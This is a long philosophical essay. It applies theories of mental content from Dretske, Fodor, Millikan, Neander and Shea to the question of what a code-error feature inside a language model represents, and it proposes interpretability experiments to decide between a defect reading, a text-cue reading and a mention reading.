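By Dretske's definition, neither feature carries the information that a snippet is defective. The definition requires the probability of a defect to be 1 when the feature is active, and for the defect feature it is 0.95. Indication requires perfect precision but no minimum recall, so a feature that detected only one defect in fifty would qualify if it never gave a false alarm.

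Dretske gives three reasons for such a strict requirement. First, copying should preserve information. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.9 would break this rule. An active defect feature would carry the information that the code is defective (0.95), and a defect would carry the information that a remark will follow (0.9), but the feature wouldn't carry the information that a remark will follow (0.86). Second, at that threshold, a signal could carry two pieces of information separately, each at 0.91, without carrying their conjunction. Third, information should be able to give you knowledge. If 94 of the 100 balls in a bag are red, you don't know that the ball you are about to draw is red.

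Dretske expected the reply that nothing is ever certain. The spring in a measuring instrument might weaken or snap, but engineers treat its condition as fixed when they work out what the pointer shows. Dretske treats channel conditions as fixed in the same way when he works out what a state indicates. A researcher might likewise say that a feature indicates defects in short Python functions, provided the text contains no deliberate jokes about crashing. This approach can be abused, because a researcher who adds a new condition after every false alarm can make almost any feature an indicator.

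A bigger difficulty is that indication can't be wrong. If R indicates C, then C is the case whenever R occurs under the channel conditions. Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. So if a feature is active on sound code under those conditions, its activity isn't an error about the code, because the feature doesn't indicate defects at all. Representation has to allow for error, and Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, quotes Dretske's 1988 explanation that a system's power to get things right approximates meaning only if the system can also get them wrong.

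The quickest way to allow for error is to lower the standard. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that if a belief's content is whatever proposition it correlates positively with, the belief can be false. But both features in the table correlate positively with both defects and mentions, so on its own this standard would give each feature both contents.

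Dretske instead let a state's content depend on its function. Blue ink on a map means that there is water at that place, even if the map-maker put it there by mistake, because blue ink has the function of carrying that information. In his 1981 theory, Dretske proposed that internal states acquire such functions through learning. Teachers show a child birds and other animals and correct the child's answers until some structure in the child's brain responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure still represents a bird, so it misrepresents the aeroplane.

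This creates a puzzle much like the one about defects and mentions. Every sample of water that a child sees while learning the word "water" also contains oxygen, so why doesn't the child's concept mean oxygen? Dretske answers that the child became sensitive to the properties that carry information about water, and that samples of rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water, would show this. The two middle rows of the table correspond to rust and air, because they are the only rows in which a defect occurs without a remark or a remark without a defect.

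From 1986, Dretske held that a state represents C if it has the function of indicating C, and that a state can have a function it sometimes fails to perform. By 1988, his theory was roughly that a state represents C if it indicated C and a learning process recruited it for that reason to cause some bodily movement. For a feature in a language model, the learning process would be training, and the counterpart of the movement would be the feature's effect on the predicted text.

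Strict indication is a problem here too. A process can recruit a state for indicating C only if the state does indicate C at the time, which means it gives no false alarms during the recruitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jerry Fodor doubted this happens often enough. It is hard to believe that it happens in a language model, because the training text is full of code that looks broken but runs. There is no reason to expect a stage of training at which a future code-error feature was active only on defective code.

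Dretske sometimes wrote of the "maximally indicated" state, as if indication came in degrees, but he never developed the idea. If it meant that a feature represents whatever it carries the most bits of information about, every feature would represent a text pattern. Given fixed weights, a feature's activity follows entirely from the text the model has read, so some pattern in that text, however complicated, will match the feature perfectly. The defect feature would represent defects under this rule, at 0.71 bits against 0.42, only if such patterns were left out of the comparison.

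### The bacterium and the magnet

Dretske met the same difficulty in 1986, when looking for a simple natural case of misrepresentation. Some ocean bacteria can't survive in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that align them with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, this leads them down towards sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria can follow it up to the surface and die.

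If the function of the magnetosomes is to indicate the direction of oxygen-free water, they have misrepresented it. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have represented it correctly, and the bacteria were unlucky. Natural selection doesn't obviously settle which function they have. The magnetosomes indicate oxygen-free water only by indicating the local field, so any selection for indicating the water was also selection for indicating the field.

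Philosophers call this the distal content problem. A state usually lies at the end of a causal chain, and the problem is to explain why it represents a remote (distal) link in that chain rather than a nearer one. For example, when you see a chair, light travels from the chair to your retinas and produces a pattern of nerve firing there, but you see the chair rather than the light or the firing.

In the code case, the causal chain runs from the defect, through the characters on the page and the network's early layers, to the feature. A feature that responds to the name `rihgt` might represent that the function will fail, or only that a name in the code matches nothing else. The second is the text-cue reading, so the distal content problem is mainly how to choose between a defect and a text cue. A future remark is a later effect of the same defect, not a link in the chain between the defect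 and the feature.

Giving the bacterium a second detector doesn't settle what its inner state represents. Suppose it could also find deep water by sensing dimmer light. The state might then represent oxygen-free water, but it might equally represent "magnetic north or dim light". This is a version of the disjunction problem, and a third detector would only add another condition to the list.

Dretske answered that a state has determinate content only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same remote condition. An animal that has learned to recognise a predator by sight can learn to recognise it by smell, by its tracks, or by another species' alarm call. The list of nearer signs can always grow and only the predator stays the same, so the state can't have the function of indicating the list.

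In *From Information to Intentionality* (1987), Loewer objected that learning ends when the animal dies. The list of signs the animal ever learned to use is then complete, and the state could represent that list after all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Loewer thought Dretske might reply by including the signs the animal could have learned, but wasn't sure this would work.

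Developers normally fix a language model's weights when training ends, which leaves it in roughly the position of Loewer's dead animal. But the model can still pick up new signs from its prompt. If the prompt explains that a company's build tool prints a blue square whenever a program crashes, a capable model can treat blue squares as a sign of a crash for the rest of the conversation. This gives it a new way to detect the same condition, even if it loses that ability when the conversation ends. Loewer could answer that only finitely many prompts fit into a model's context, so the list of signs is still closed in principle. But the list would be unimaginably long, and its entries would have nothing in common except what they indicate about crashes. It's doubtful that anyone would prefer such a list as an account of what the feature represents.

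A more damaging objection to requiring open-ended learning is that much of perception seems to be innate, and it would be odd if innate visual states couldn't represent chairs, or be wrong about them. In 1988 Dretske stopped requiring such learning for a state to have content, but still required it for the kind of content that explains behaviour. This change reopened the question of how innate states come to represent distant things. It also means that a feature with only one route to defects might still represent them, so the number of routes is better treated as evidence of representation than as part of its definition.

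### New routes to the same defect

As evidence, it suggests an experiment. Take this short program:

```
def lookup(key):
    return "41"

lookup("age") + 1
```

Python stops with an error at the last line because it can't add a number to a string. Without the quotation marks around `41`, the last line gives 42. Templeton and colleagues found that adding strings to integers was one of the faults that activated the Claude 3 Sonnet feature in ordinary text, so the feature should have a fair chance of activating on the plain version. An experimenter can then hide the body of the function and give the model other information about the same fault.

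| What the model can use | Broken version | Sound version |
|---|---|---|
| The body of the function | `return "41"` | `return 41` |
| Only its type signature | `lookup(key: str) -> str` | `lookup(key: str) -> int` |
| Only a test log | `expected 41, got '41'` | `expected 41, got 41` |
| Rules for an invented language | angle brackets mark strings | angle brackets mark numbers |

A type signature states what kind of value a function takes and returns. The test log omits the word "FAILED" because a feature could respond to that word without tracking anything about the program. In the last row, both versions of the prompt contain the same program, `<41> + 1`, and differ only in the rules that come before it. The experimenter measures the feature at the final `+ 1`, which is the same in the broken and sound versions of each pair.

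On the text-cue reading, the feature might pass in the first row, since a number inside quotation marks is a simple cue, but it has no obvious way to pass in the last row, because nobody had written those rules when the model was trained. If the feature is more active on the broken version in all four rows, the defect is by far the simplest thing the cases share. Dretske makes the same point about perception, arguing that when many inputs with no physical property in common lead to the same result, we can state the regularity only in terms of the information they carry.

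If the feature failed to activate, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model may not have detected that the program is broken. The experimenter can check this by presenting the same material as a terminal session and looking at the model's next-token probabilities. If the model gives an error message high probability and the feature is inactive, the feature doesn't respond to faults detected from the program itself. If the model favors 42, it missed the fault, and the feature's inactivity is little evidence about what it represents.

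The available results provide only partial support. The Claude 3 Sonnet feature responds to the same misspelling in three programming languages, which is some evidence of generality. But all three languages existed long before the model was trained, so it could have learned a separate cue for each. The misspelling is also visible in every prompt. The direction that Ribeiro and colleagues derived from small edits failed on BigCodeBench when they tested it on independent solutions, which were in effect a second route.

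Success in every row would still leave one version of the distal content problem. All four routes might lead to a single state in an earlier layer that registers a mismatch between types, and that state might activate the feature. Someone could then argue that the feature represents only the earlier state. The text-cue reading would still fail, because the earlier state would itself be responding to the same defect through four different kinds of text.

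This experiment doesn't rule out the mention reading, because each broken version also makes an error message or a complaint more likely. To test that reading, the experimenter can keep the code sound and make a remark about a defect more likely in several unrelated ways, such as a reviewer who finds fault with everything, an instruction to list at least three bugs, or a form whose next heading is "Problems found". Activity across all of these would suggest that a likely remark is what the cases have in common. If the feature stays inactive in these cases but still separates broken from sound code when the reviewer never comments, the defect reading is the better explanation.

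The experimenter can also vary the likelihood by degrees. In 1995 Dretske wrote that a system represents a property by entering different states for different values of that property, as part of the visual system does for the orientation of a line. A feature that represents the likelihood of a mention should therefore become steadily more active as the reviewer's record goes from one complaint in ten reviews to five and then to nine, with the code unchanged. A defect feature might also have intermediate values, for instance when the model assigns a middling probability to the code working, but a record of indiscriminate complaints is not evidence about this program, so it should not change that feature's activity.

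## Fodor on asymmetric dependence

Suppose a certain state occurs in your brain whenever you get a good look at a horse. One dark night you see a cow across a field, and the same state occurs. The obvious description is that the state represents a horse and you mistook the cow for one. But if a state represents whatever reliably causes it, this one represents "horse, or cow on a dark night", so you made no mistake.

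The American philosopher Jerry Fodor described the disjunction problem in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984). If something besides horses also triggers a state that is supposed to represent horses, the state correlates better with "horse or that other thing" than with "horse" alone. On a theory that bases content on correlation, the state therefore represents the disjunction, and every apparent error counts as correct. The same problem arises with code. The Claude 3 Sonnet feature is active on `repeat("hello", -1)`, which runs without an error. That looks like a false alarm, unless the feature represents "defect, or negative number where a count belongs".

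Dretske answered in 1981 that content is fixed during a learning period, so later misfires count as errors. Fodor objected that this ignores what would have happened if a cow had wandered past in the dark during the lessons. It would have triggered the child's "horse" state too, so the lessons connected the state with "horse, or cow on a dark night" all along. If Dretske replies that the teacher would have corrected the child, then the content depends on what the teacher meant to teach. A theory of content can't take the teacher's intentions for granted, because they have content themselves.

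### Fodor's conditions

Fodor gave his own solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987). The cow triggers the "horse" state only because it looks like a horse and horses trigger that state. If horses didn't trigger it, the cow wouldn't either. But if the cow stopped triggering it because you had learned to tell cows from horses in the dark, horses still would. Fodor called this one-way relation asymmetric dependence, and proposed that a state represents the cause on which all its other causes depend.

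By the time of *A Theory of Content* (1990), the proposal had four parts, which Mariano lists in *Double Disjunctivitis*. Put in terms of horses, a state represents horses if:

1. it is a law that horses cause the state;
2. horses have actually caused it on some occasions;
3. anything else that causes it does so only because horses do, and not the other way round;
4. some occurrences of the state actually have other causes.

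The law in condition 1 holds only when other things are equal, so a horse that you fail to notice is not a counterexample. Hilary Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, compares the law to a geologist's claim that one kind of rock lies below another.

Condition 2 rules out things the thinker has never encountered. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, imagines a substance on Pluto that no human could ever tell apart from water. It would trigger our "water" state if we came across it, but it never has, so condition 2 excludes it. But the condition also means that no simple state could represent unicorns, because no unicorn has ever caused anything.

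Condition 4 is surprising because it requires some activity with no defect present, whereas Dretske's strict notion of indication allowed no false alarms. Suppose that fires blacken a ceiling only by producing smoke, and that nothing but smoke blackens it. The fire's effect depends on the smoke's effect and not the reverse, yet nobody thinks the black patch represents smoke. Rønning's *Naturalizing Meaning* (2008) quotes Fodor's explanation that such chains lack "robustness", by which he meant that a symbol keeps its meaning whatever causes it. A feature active only on defective code would fail condition 4, but it might still represent defects for some other reason, since Fodor offered these conditions as sufficient for content, not necessary.

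Rønning also quotes Fodor's restriction that the dependence must hold between two ways of causing the same state. This matters for networks because one feature often depends on another. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found a dependence between features for capitals and features for saying a capital, but we can't infer from it what either group represents.

### Present dependence and past dependence

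Fodor used "only because" to describe how a state works now, not how it arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains why with Pavlov's dog, which salivates at a bell only because it first salivated at food. Despite this historical dependence, salivation is not a thought about food. Someone might also learn to apply a "dog" symbol to dogs entirely by looking at foxes, but we wouldn't want that to make the symbol mean "fox."

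A language model may well have learned to detect misspelled variables because error messages and reviewers' remarks followed them in its training text. On Fodor's account, this origin doesn't favour the view that the feature represents the likelihood of a mention. The feature may now respond to a misspelling whether or not anyone is likely to comment, just as a violinist who learned to notice wrong notes from a teacher's frown can later hear them when practising alone.

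### Which cause depends on which

Signs in the existing text that a remark is coming can activate a feature, but the remark itself can't, because effects don't come before their causes. A defect is one such sign. Others, such as a reviewer's habit of complaining about every change, have nothing to do with the code.

Suppose a feature is active on the misspelled `add`, and also on the correct `add` when the prompt shows a reviewer who has rejected each of the last ten changes. On the defect reading, the reviewer is like the cow at night. The rejections cause the model to misclassify correct code as broken, and this activates the feature only because broken code does. On the mention reading, the feature is accurate in both cases, because a complaint is likely in both, and the misspelling activates it only because misspellings draw complaints. The feature might also have the disjunctive content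 "defect or fault-finding reviewer", with each cause activating it independently of the other.

Each possibility predicts a different pattern when an experimenter breaks one link and checks another:

| Link broken | Question | Defect reading | Mention reading | Disjunctive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the reviewer's record to the feature | Does the misspelling still activate it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
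| From defects to the feature | Does the reviewer's record still activate it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| From defects to expected remarks | Does the misspelling still activate it? | Yes | No | Yes |

The mention reading needs a different test from the defect reading. A misspelling makes a remark more likely even when the model has no information about the reviewer, so a mention feature would still respond to misspellings after losing access to the reviewer's record. To test whether the feature responds to defects only because they make remarks more likely, as the mention reading predicts, the experimenter has to stop defects from predicting remarks.

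### Cutting pathways

The first two rows require changing activity inside the network. To break the link from the reviewer, the experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ only in whether the reviewer's record is harsh or lenient, and finds the parts of the network that carry this difference to the token where the feature is measured. The experimenter then replaces their activity in the harsh prompt with their activity in the lenient one (a form of ablation) and checks whether the feature still responds to the misspelling. For the reverse test, the experimenter replaces the signals that carry the misspelled name with those from the correctly spelled version and checks whether the harsh record still activates the feature.

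The result depends on which connection the experimenter cuts. The misspelling and the reviewer's harsh record may both act on an earlier state, which then activates the feature. Cutting the connection between the misspelling and that state leaves the effect of the harsh record intact, even if the defect reading is true, while cutting the one between that state and the feature removes both effects.

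Robert Cummins raised this difficulty against Fodor in *Covariance II*, using mice and shrews. Both animals trigger a person's "mouse" state by looking mousy. If mice die out, shrews still trigger the state, but if mousy looks lose their effect, neither animal triggers it. To get the asymmetry Fodor wants, you have to break the link between shrews and the mousy look in one case, and the link between the mousy look and the "mouse" state in the other. Cummins concedes that Fodor could write these separate rules into the definition, but doubts that the result would explain why the state represents mice.

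Still, if the two signals reach the feature by entirely separate routes, the defect reading loses support, because on that reading the rejections affect the feature by making the model treat the code as broken. If the signals share a route, the experimenter can check what else the harsh record changes. If the model treats the code as broken, it should also assign a lower probability to `add(1, 2)` printing `3` in a session that the reviewer never sees, whereas if it only predicts a complaint, that probability should stay the same.

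### Retraining on text without remarks

The last row of the table requires changing what the model predicts. One way to do this is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new text. The new text would contain plenty of broken code, but the reviewers would approve all of it and the terminal sessions would end before any error message. The experimenter would first confirm that the model had stopped predicting remarks about defects, and then measure the feature on the misspelled `add`. The feature should still respond if it represents the defect, and stop responding if it represents the likelihood that someone will mention one.

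Detecting defects must still help the model predict the new text, for instance because the next version of each file corrects them without comment. Otherwise the model might stop detecting defects, and the feature's response to them would disappear whether it represented the defect or the likelihood of a mention.

Even with that precaution, the result is weaker evidence about the original network than a cut would be. An objection by the philosopher Ned Block, which Mariano reports, helps to show why. The word "cow" could have meant "tree", in which case trees would have triggered it and cows would not. So it seems that trees could trigger the word even if cows did not. Fodor replied that Block had imagined two changes, breaking the link from cows and adding a link from trees, whereas the account concerns what happens if you break only the link from cows.

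Fine-tuning can alter weights throughout the network, so it may create a new link from defects to the feature while it removes the old one. If the feature still responds to defects afterward, its content might therefore have changed. The response might also survive because the model learned to suppress remarks in its last layers while an earlier feature went on predicting them. Fodor's dependence is also supposed to hold at a single moment, so that breaking one link breaks the others immediately, but the experimenter observes the feature only after thousands of training steps.

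Fine-tuning a second copy of the model for just as long on the same code, with the remarks left in, would show which changes come from further training in general. The basic problem would remain, because the tested network is no longer the original one.

### Thinking about bugs that aren't there

When a user asks a model, "What is an off-by-one error?", a code-error feature becomes active even though the prompt contains no code. It would be strange to call this a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes someone think of a dog. No dog is present, and the person doesn't believe that one is. Boghossian points out that one thought can also trigger another, as when the mistaken thought that platypuses aren't mammals leads to the thought that cows are.

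These cases are a problem for any theory on which a state represents whatever causes it, because the "dog" state would then represent "dog, or question about Fido". They are also a problem for theories that rely on ideal conditions under which only dogs trigger the state, since nothing has gone wrong when a question triggers it. Fodor answers that the question triggers the state only because dogs trigger it.

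On this account, a feature that responds to the word "bug" could still represent defects, if the word activates it only because defects do. The response is therefore compatible with the defect reading, even though it seems to support the text-cue reading. Similarly, a feature that represents the likelihood of a mention could be active when a user asks why reviewers complain so much, although nobody is about to complain, if the question activates it only because likely mentions do.

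An experimenter can test whether talk about bugs makes the model misrepresent correct code as broken by putting a question about misspelled variables before a Python session that contains the correct `add`. If the feature is active during the question but the model then predicts `3` as the output of `add(1, 2)`, the earlier activity did not represent this code as broken. If the feature stays active and the model predicts an error message, the talk has probably caused the model to misrepresent the code.

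The distinction is of little help to a company that uses the feature as an alarm. The alarm would hold back a code change that has no defect if its comments discuss an old bug, even though the feature had not misrepresented anything.

Talk about bugs also complicates the surgery described above, because the word "bug" may reach the feature by a different route from broken code. A feature that represents defects might still respond to the word after the experimenter has cut its access to code, just as a person who goes blind can still think of a dog when asked about Fido. The reviewer's past comments in that experiment should therefore say something like "rejected" and avoid words for defects.

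### Nearer causes

Fodor also faces the distal content problem. A horse you see triggers your "horse" state only through a pattern of light on your retinas. If horses came to look different, they would stop producing that pattern, but the pattern would still trigger the state. If the pattern stopped triggering the state, the horses you see would stop triggering it too. The horse's effect therefore depends on the pattern's effect and not the reverse, which suggests that the state represents the pattern.

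Fodor replied, in a passage that Boghossian quotes, that no single pattern plays this role. A glimpse, a whiff or a piece of background theory can each lead someone to think of a cow. The list of such routes is endless, so it can't be the content of a simple state, and the cow is the only candidate left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this creates a new difficulty. If there are many separate routes, breaking one leaves the others working, so there may be no single link on which all the rest depend.

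Fodor's reply works for a code-error feature only if the feature also responds to the same fault in unfamiliar text, as in the `lookup` experiment. If it responds only to a few patterns, such as a name that matches nothing else and a slash followed by a zero, then the list of cues is short, and Fodor's account supports the text-cue reading.

### Is the dependence really one-way?

Putnam doubts that the dependence Fodor describes always runs in one direction. Pictures of cats make people say "cat", and Fodor's theory requires that cats would still do this if pictures didn't. But if pictures lost this effect, the most likely reason might be that most people no longer knew what cats look like, and then cats would mostly lose it too. Fodor could answer that cats need only cause the word sometimes, and a few zoologists would still recognise one. Putnam thinks people who pretend to be soldiers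 are a harder case for Fodor. If these impostors never made anyone say "soldier", the word would probably have changed its meaning, since nobody can spot every impostor.

The code counterpart of a perfect impostor is a sound program whose visible text is identical to that of a broken one:

```
from helpers import *

def add(left, right):
    return left + rihgt
```

If `helpers.py` defines `rihgt` as a number, `add(1, 2)` runs without an error. If it doesn't define `rihgt`, the call fails. A model that sees only these lines must respond to both programs in the same way, so neither program can lose its effect on the feature unless the other does too. Fodor's conditions require the dependence to run in only one direction, so they don't give the feature the content "defect".

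A defender of Fodor can reply that the experimenter only has to add `helpers.py` to the prompt. If the feature then stops activating for the sound program but still activates for the broken one, the sound program's effect can disappear while the broken program's effect remains, as Fodor's account requires. This reply doesn't cover programs whose faults the model could not detect however much text it received. Boghossian makes the same objection using the substance that nobody can distinguish from water. He adds that requiring water to have actually caused the state would not help, because traces of the other substance might be in our lakes and might occasionally have caused the state too.

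### Whether the account assumes meaning

Fodor wanted to explain content without using any notion that already involves content, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common objection that he failed. A "dog" state is some pattern of activity in the brain, and it's hard to see why a fox should be able to produce that pattern only because dogs can. The natural explanation is that the pattern means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, but that relies on the content Fodor was trying to explain. Putnam has a related worry about asking what would happen if cats didn't make people say "cat". The easiest such situation to imagine is one in which the word refers to something else, and Fodor can't appeal to that without assuming what reference is.

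Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa added that an electrode could produce the "dog" pattern directly, whether or not dogs could produce it. The electrode's effect doesn't depend on dogs' ability to cause the pattern, so the state fails Fodor's conditions. Steering is the same kind of intervention, because it activates a code-error feature without a defect causing the activation.

Both objections are easier to answer for a language model than for a brain. Everything a model ordinarily responds to, whether text or images, reaches it as input, so a defender of Fodor can exclude steering by counting only causes that arrive as input, a rule that does not mention meaning. An experimenter can also describe a dependence between two routes using only activations and weights, without first deciding what the feature represents. The experimenter must still justify where to cut. If the only reason to prefer one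 cut over another is that it gives the feature the content "defect", the experimenter has assumed the answer.

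## Millikan, Neander and Shea on content and function

With every beat, a heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. Many philosophers of biology explain the difference historically. Pumping blood helped ancestral animals survive, which is part of why animals have hearts today, whereas the sound made no difference. On this view, an item's function is a selected effect, an effect that explains why things of its type survived and spread.

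A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, and a trait can even fail at its function most of the time. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), the American philosopher Ruth Millikan gives the example of the blink reflex, which may close the eye uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out. Keeping things out is still its function. If content depends on functions like these, a state can be wrong about its subject without ever having been reliable. Dretske's account, by contrast, required a period in which the state gave no false alarms.

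Theories that base content on functions are called teleosemantic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their defenders seldom restrict selection to biological evolution. Many include learning, and some include any process that keeps certain structures and discards others, so training might give a language model's features functions too. That leaves open what training selects a code-error feature for. Even philosophers who agree about a state's history can disagree about its content, as they do in the standard example of a frog.

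### Was the frog wrong?

A frog snaps at small, dark things that move past it. In a pond these are mostly insects, but the frog will also snap at a pellet. If certain cells in its visual system fire in response to the pellet, have they misrepresented it?

In "Biosemantics" (1989), Millikan argues that a representation stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. The consumer can be another animal. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* gives the example of vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one alarm call, look up at a second and look down at a third. These responses protect them from leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, and the calls represent those predators.

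For the frog, the consumer is the system that controls the tongue, and its function is to feed the frog. According to Millikan, when this system fed ancestral frogs, it succeeded because the cells' firing corresponded to food within reach. The firing therefore represents "frog food here now", and is false when the pellet triggers it. Millikan calls this correspondence a Normal condition. The capital letter marks a technical sense, because the condition only has to have held on the occasions that explain why the system exists, even if most snaps missed.

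Karen Neander looked instead at what the producer has the function of responding to. In a review of her book *A Mark of the Mental*, Martinez gives the example of a gland that releases the hormone melatonin when the light dims. The frog's visual system evolved to respond to things that are small, dark and moving. It can't have evolved to respond to nutritional value, which it can't detect. Neander therefore concluded that the firing represents "something small, dark and moving", which is true of the pellet, so the frog did not misrepresent it. Her theory still allows for error, since frogs with certain brain injuries snap at an experimenter's hand or at their own limbs.

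In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the British philosopher Nicholas Shea starts with the task a system performs. The system must achieve some outcome from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and natural selection, learning or something similar must have stabilised that outcome. The system's internal states must also stand in relations to the world that help it achieve the outcome. These relations include correlation and structural correspondence, which is the relation between a map and a territory. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, cells that tend to fire together correspond to places that are close together, and the rat uses this correspondence to plan routes.

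A state usually correlates with many things, so Shea chooses the correlation that explains success most directly. The firing of the frog's cells correlates with little black things, but this explains how the frog gets fed only if we add that little black things are usually nutritious. The correlation with nutritious flying objects explains it without that addition. Shea therefore takes the firing to represent a nutritious flying object, and agrees with Millikan that it misrepresents the pellet.

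Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, objects that this choice reflects our taste in explanations. The firing correlates with flies, with small dark things and with nutritious objects, and the frog exploits all three correlations equally. Shea replies that explanatory relations are objective. He has a point, because once we know whether the frog swallowed something nutritious, we learn nothing more about whether it got fed by finding out that the object was dark. But this holds only because we took the task to be getting fed. If we had described the task as catching small dark things, the same reasoning would have supported Neander's answer.

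### Who uses a code-error feature?

Shea holds that accounts like his apply equally to deep neural networks. In the code case, the producer is the part of the network that leads up to the feature, and the consumers are the later layers that use it. They might use it for several jobs:

| Job of the later layers | What must be the case for the feature's activity to help |
|---|---|
| Predict the next line of a terminal session | The interpreter is about to report an error |
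| Predict a reviewer's comment | The reviewer is about to complain |
| Predict the next version of a file | The programmer is about to change the faulty line |
| Write a program that passes its tests | The code so far has a defect to repair or work around |

If the feature serves only the first two jobs, Millikan's theory favours the mention reading. An unmentioned defect is as useless to the feature's consumers as a pellet is to a frog. Defects help these consumers only because remarks usually follow, just as dark specks help the frog only because they are usually food.

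The same theory gives a different result if the feature serves all four jobs. Programmers often correct a line without comment, so the third job can succeed when no one mentions the defect. Each job still has its own immediate condition, and someone could argue that the feature has a separate content for each consumer. But if it has a single content, a defect is the best candidate, because only a defect helps to explain success at every job.

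Shea's theory gives similar results for a slightly different reason. If the task is to predict error messages, a correlation with upcoming error messages explains success directly, while a correlation with defects explains it only if we add that defects lead to error messages. If the task is to write working programs, a correlation with defects gives the more direct explanation, because success doesn't depend on whether anyone comments on them. Egan's objection therefore applies here too, since the choice of task description largely determines the content.

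Neander's theory makes the mention reading harder to defend, because the earlier layers can't respond to a remark nobody has written yet. Martinez notes in a review that she meant her theory only for sensory and perceptual states, so a defender of the mention reading could say that it doesn't cover forecasts. A defender could also reply that the earlier layers may have the function of responding to signs of a coming remark, such as a reviewer's record of complaints. But if the feature responds only to code, regardless of the reviewer, her theory allows only the defect reading and the text-cue reading.

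The choice between those two depends on what the earlier layers can detect. Perhaps they can't detect defects, just as a frog's eye can't detect protein. To test this, an experimenter could add the line `rihgt = 5` before the misspelled `add`, so that the call no longer fails. If the feature becomes inactive, the earlier layers are responding to more than the misspelled name itself.

A feature that responds to a code defect does so through the characters on the page. Under Neander's rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a state represents the remoter of two causes if the system evolved to respond to the nearer one as a means of responding to the remoter one, and not the reverse. A visual system, for example, responds to patterns of light in order to respond to objects. If training likewise gave the network a response to odd names as a means of responding to defects,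 the feature represents the defect.

Millikan and Neander could agree about every weight and activation in a network and still disagree about what one of its features represents. Suppose a feature responds only to faulty code, and later layers use it only to predict complaints. On Neander's theory it represents the fault, and on Millikan's it represents the coming complaint. If the model reads the misspelled `add` in a conversation with a reviewer who never comments, the feature's activity is correct on Neander's theory and an error on Millikan's.

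The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented creatures called the kimu to show how strange Millikan's side of such a disagreement can look. A mutation makes the kimu enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state that leads the kimu uphill represents "fewer snorf this way". Pietroski points out that the kimu would walk eagerly towards a red flag planted among the snorf, and that a kimu might not recognise a snorf standing in front of it.

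Millikan accepts the result and argues that a state can represent something other than what triggers it. Otherwise, she says, a tortoise could never represent its food as food, since nutritional value is invisible. Neander thought her own kind of answer fits vision science better, because vision scientists generally hold that the visual system represents surface features first and uses them to work out anything deeper.

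Someone investigating a false alarm from a code-error feature would probably find Neander's description more useful, because it concerns what sets the feature off. Millikan's description is better for explaining why the network has the feature.

### Describing and directing

Millikan's 1995 paper gives a reason to think that one feature could involve both the defect and the coming remark. It begins with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list that can serve as either a shopping list or an inventory. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when the list is for shopping and in the list when it is an inventory. Millikan calls the shopping list directive and the inventory descriptive.

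Some representations both describe and direct, and Millikan names them after the pushmi-pullyu, the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen calls its chicks to food, the call has the function of bringing them over, so it directs them to come and eat. The call can benefit them in the usual way only if there is food there, so it also has a different, descriptive content, that there is food in that place. The call is simpler than a description combined with an instruction, because the chicks come without first forming a belief about food, consulting their desire to eat or working out what to do.

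A code-error feature could work in the same way, both describing the code as defective and directing later layers to produce the word "error". If the code is broken but other signals in the network keep the model from commenting, the description is true but the directive is not fulfilled. The opposite happened when Templeton and colleagues forced their feature on for a correct `add` function. The model wrote an error message, which fulfilled the directive, but the description was false because the code had no defect.

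This would explain why the feature seems to be about code when researchers look at what activates it and about speech when they look at what it causes. However, the mention reading treats the feature as a forecast rather than a directive to write "error". A forecast is wrong if no remark is likely, but a directive that nothing carries out isn't wrong in that way, just as a shopping list isn't false if the shop has run out of eggs.

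When a model writes the text itself, describing what comes next and directing it are nearly the same. Raising the probability of "error" both forecasts the word and makes the model more likely to write it. Millikan says something similar about human intentions, which direct what we do and also describe our future, so that we can plan around it. But when a model reads text that someone else has written, nothing it does can affect the next word. A directive could at most make the model give "error" a high probability.

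Two objections weaken this proposal. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if we combine it with the core of Millikan's theory, every representation both describes and directs. If so, calling a code-error feature a pushmi-pullyu representation doesn't distinguish it from any other representation. Ward (2026) argues that we should attribute directive content much more sparingly. On Ward's account, a directive state helps explain how a system reaches an outcome under varying conditions, and its contribution must be separable from any particular behaviour.

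A feature that only raised the probability of the word "error" would fail Ward's condition. The case that it represents a code defect would be stronger if the same steering made the model print an error message in a terminal session, write a complaint in a French code review and enter "no" in a form field for whether the program works.

The number of consumers also matters. Millikan thinks a purely descriptive representation is useful only to a system that can combine it with its goals. If later layers use the same feature to predict an error message in one context and a silent correction in another, the feature is more like a pure description, and what the model does about the defect depends on the rest of the context. If the feature's activity always makes a complaint more likely, it is more like the hen's call.

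### Too many things went right together

Fodor objected that functions are too indeterminate to fix content. Suppose that all flies in the frog's pond are small dark moving things, and vice versa. Then detecting flies helps the frog exactly as much as detecting small dark moving things, and the mechanism's evolutionary history doesn't determine which of the two it is for detecting.

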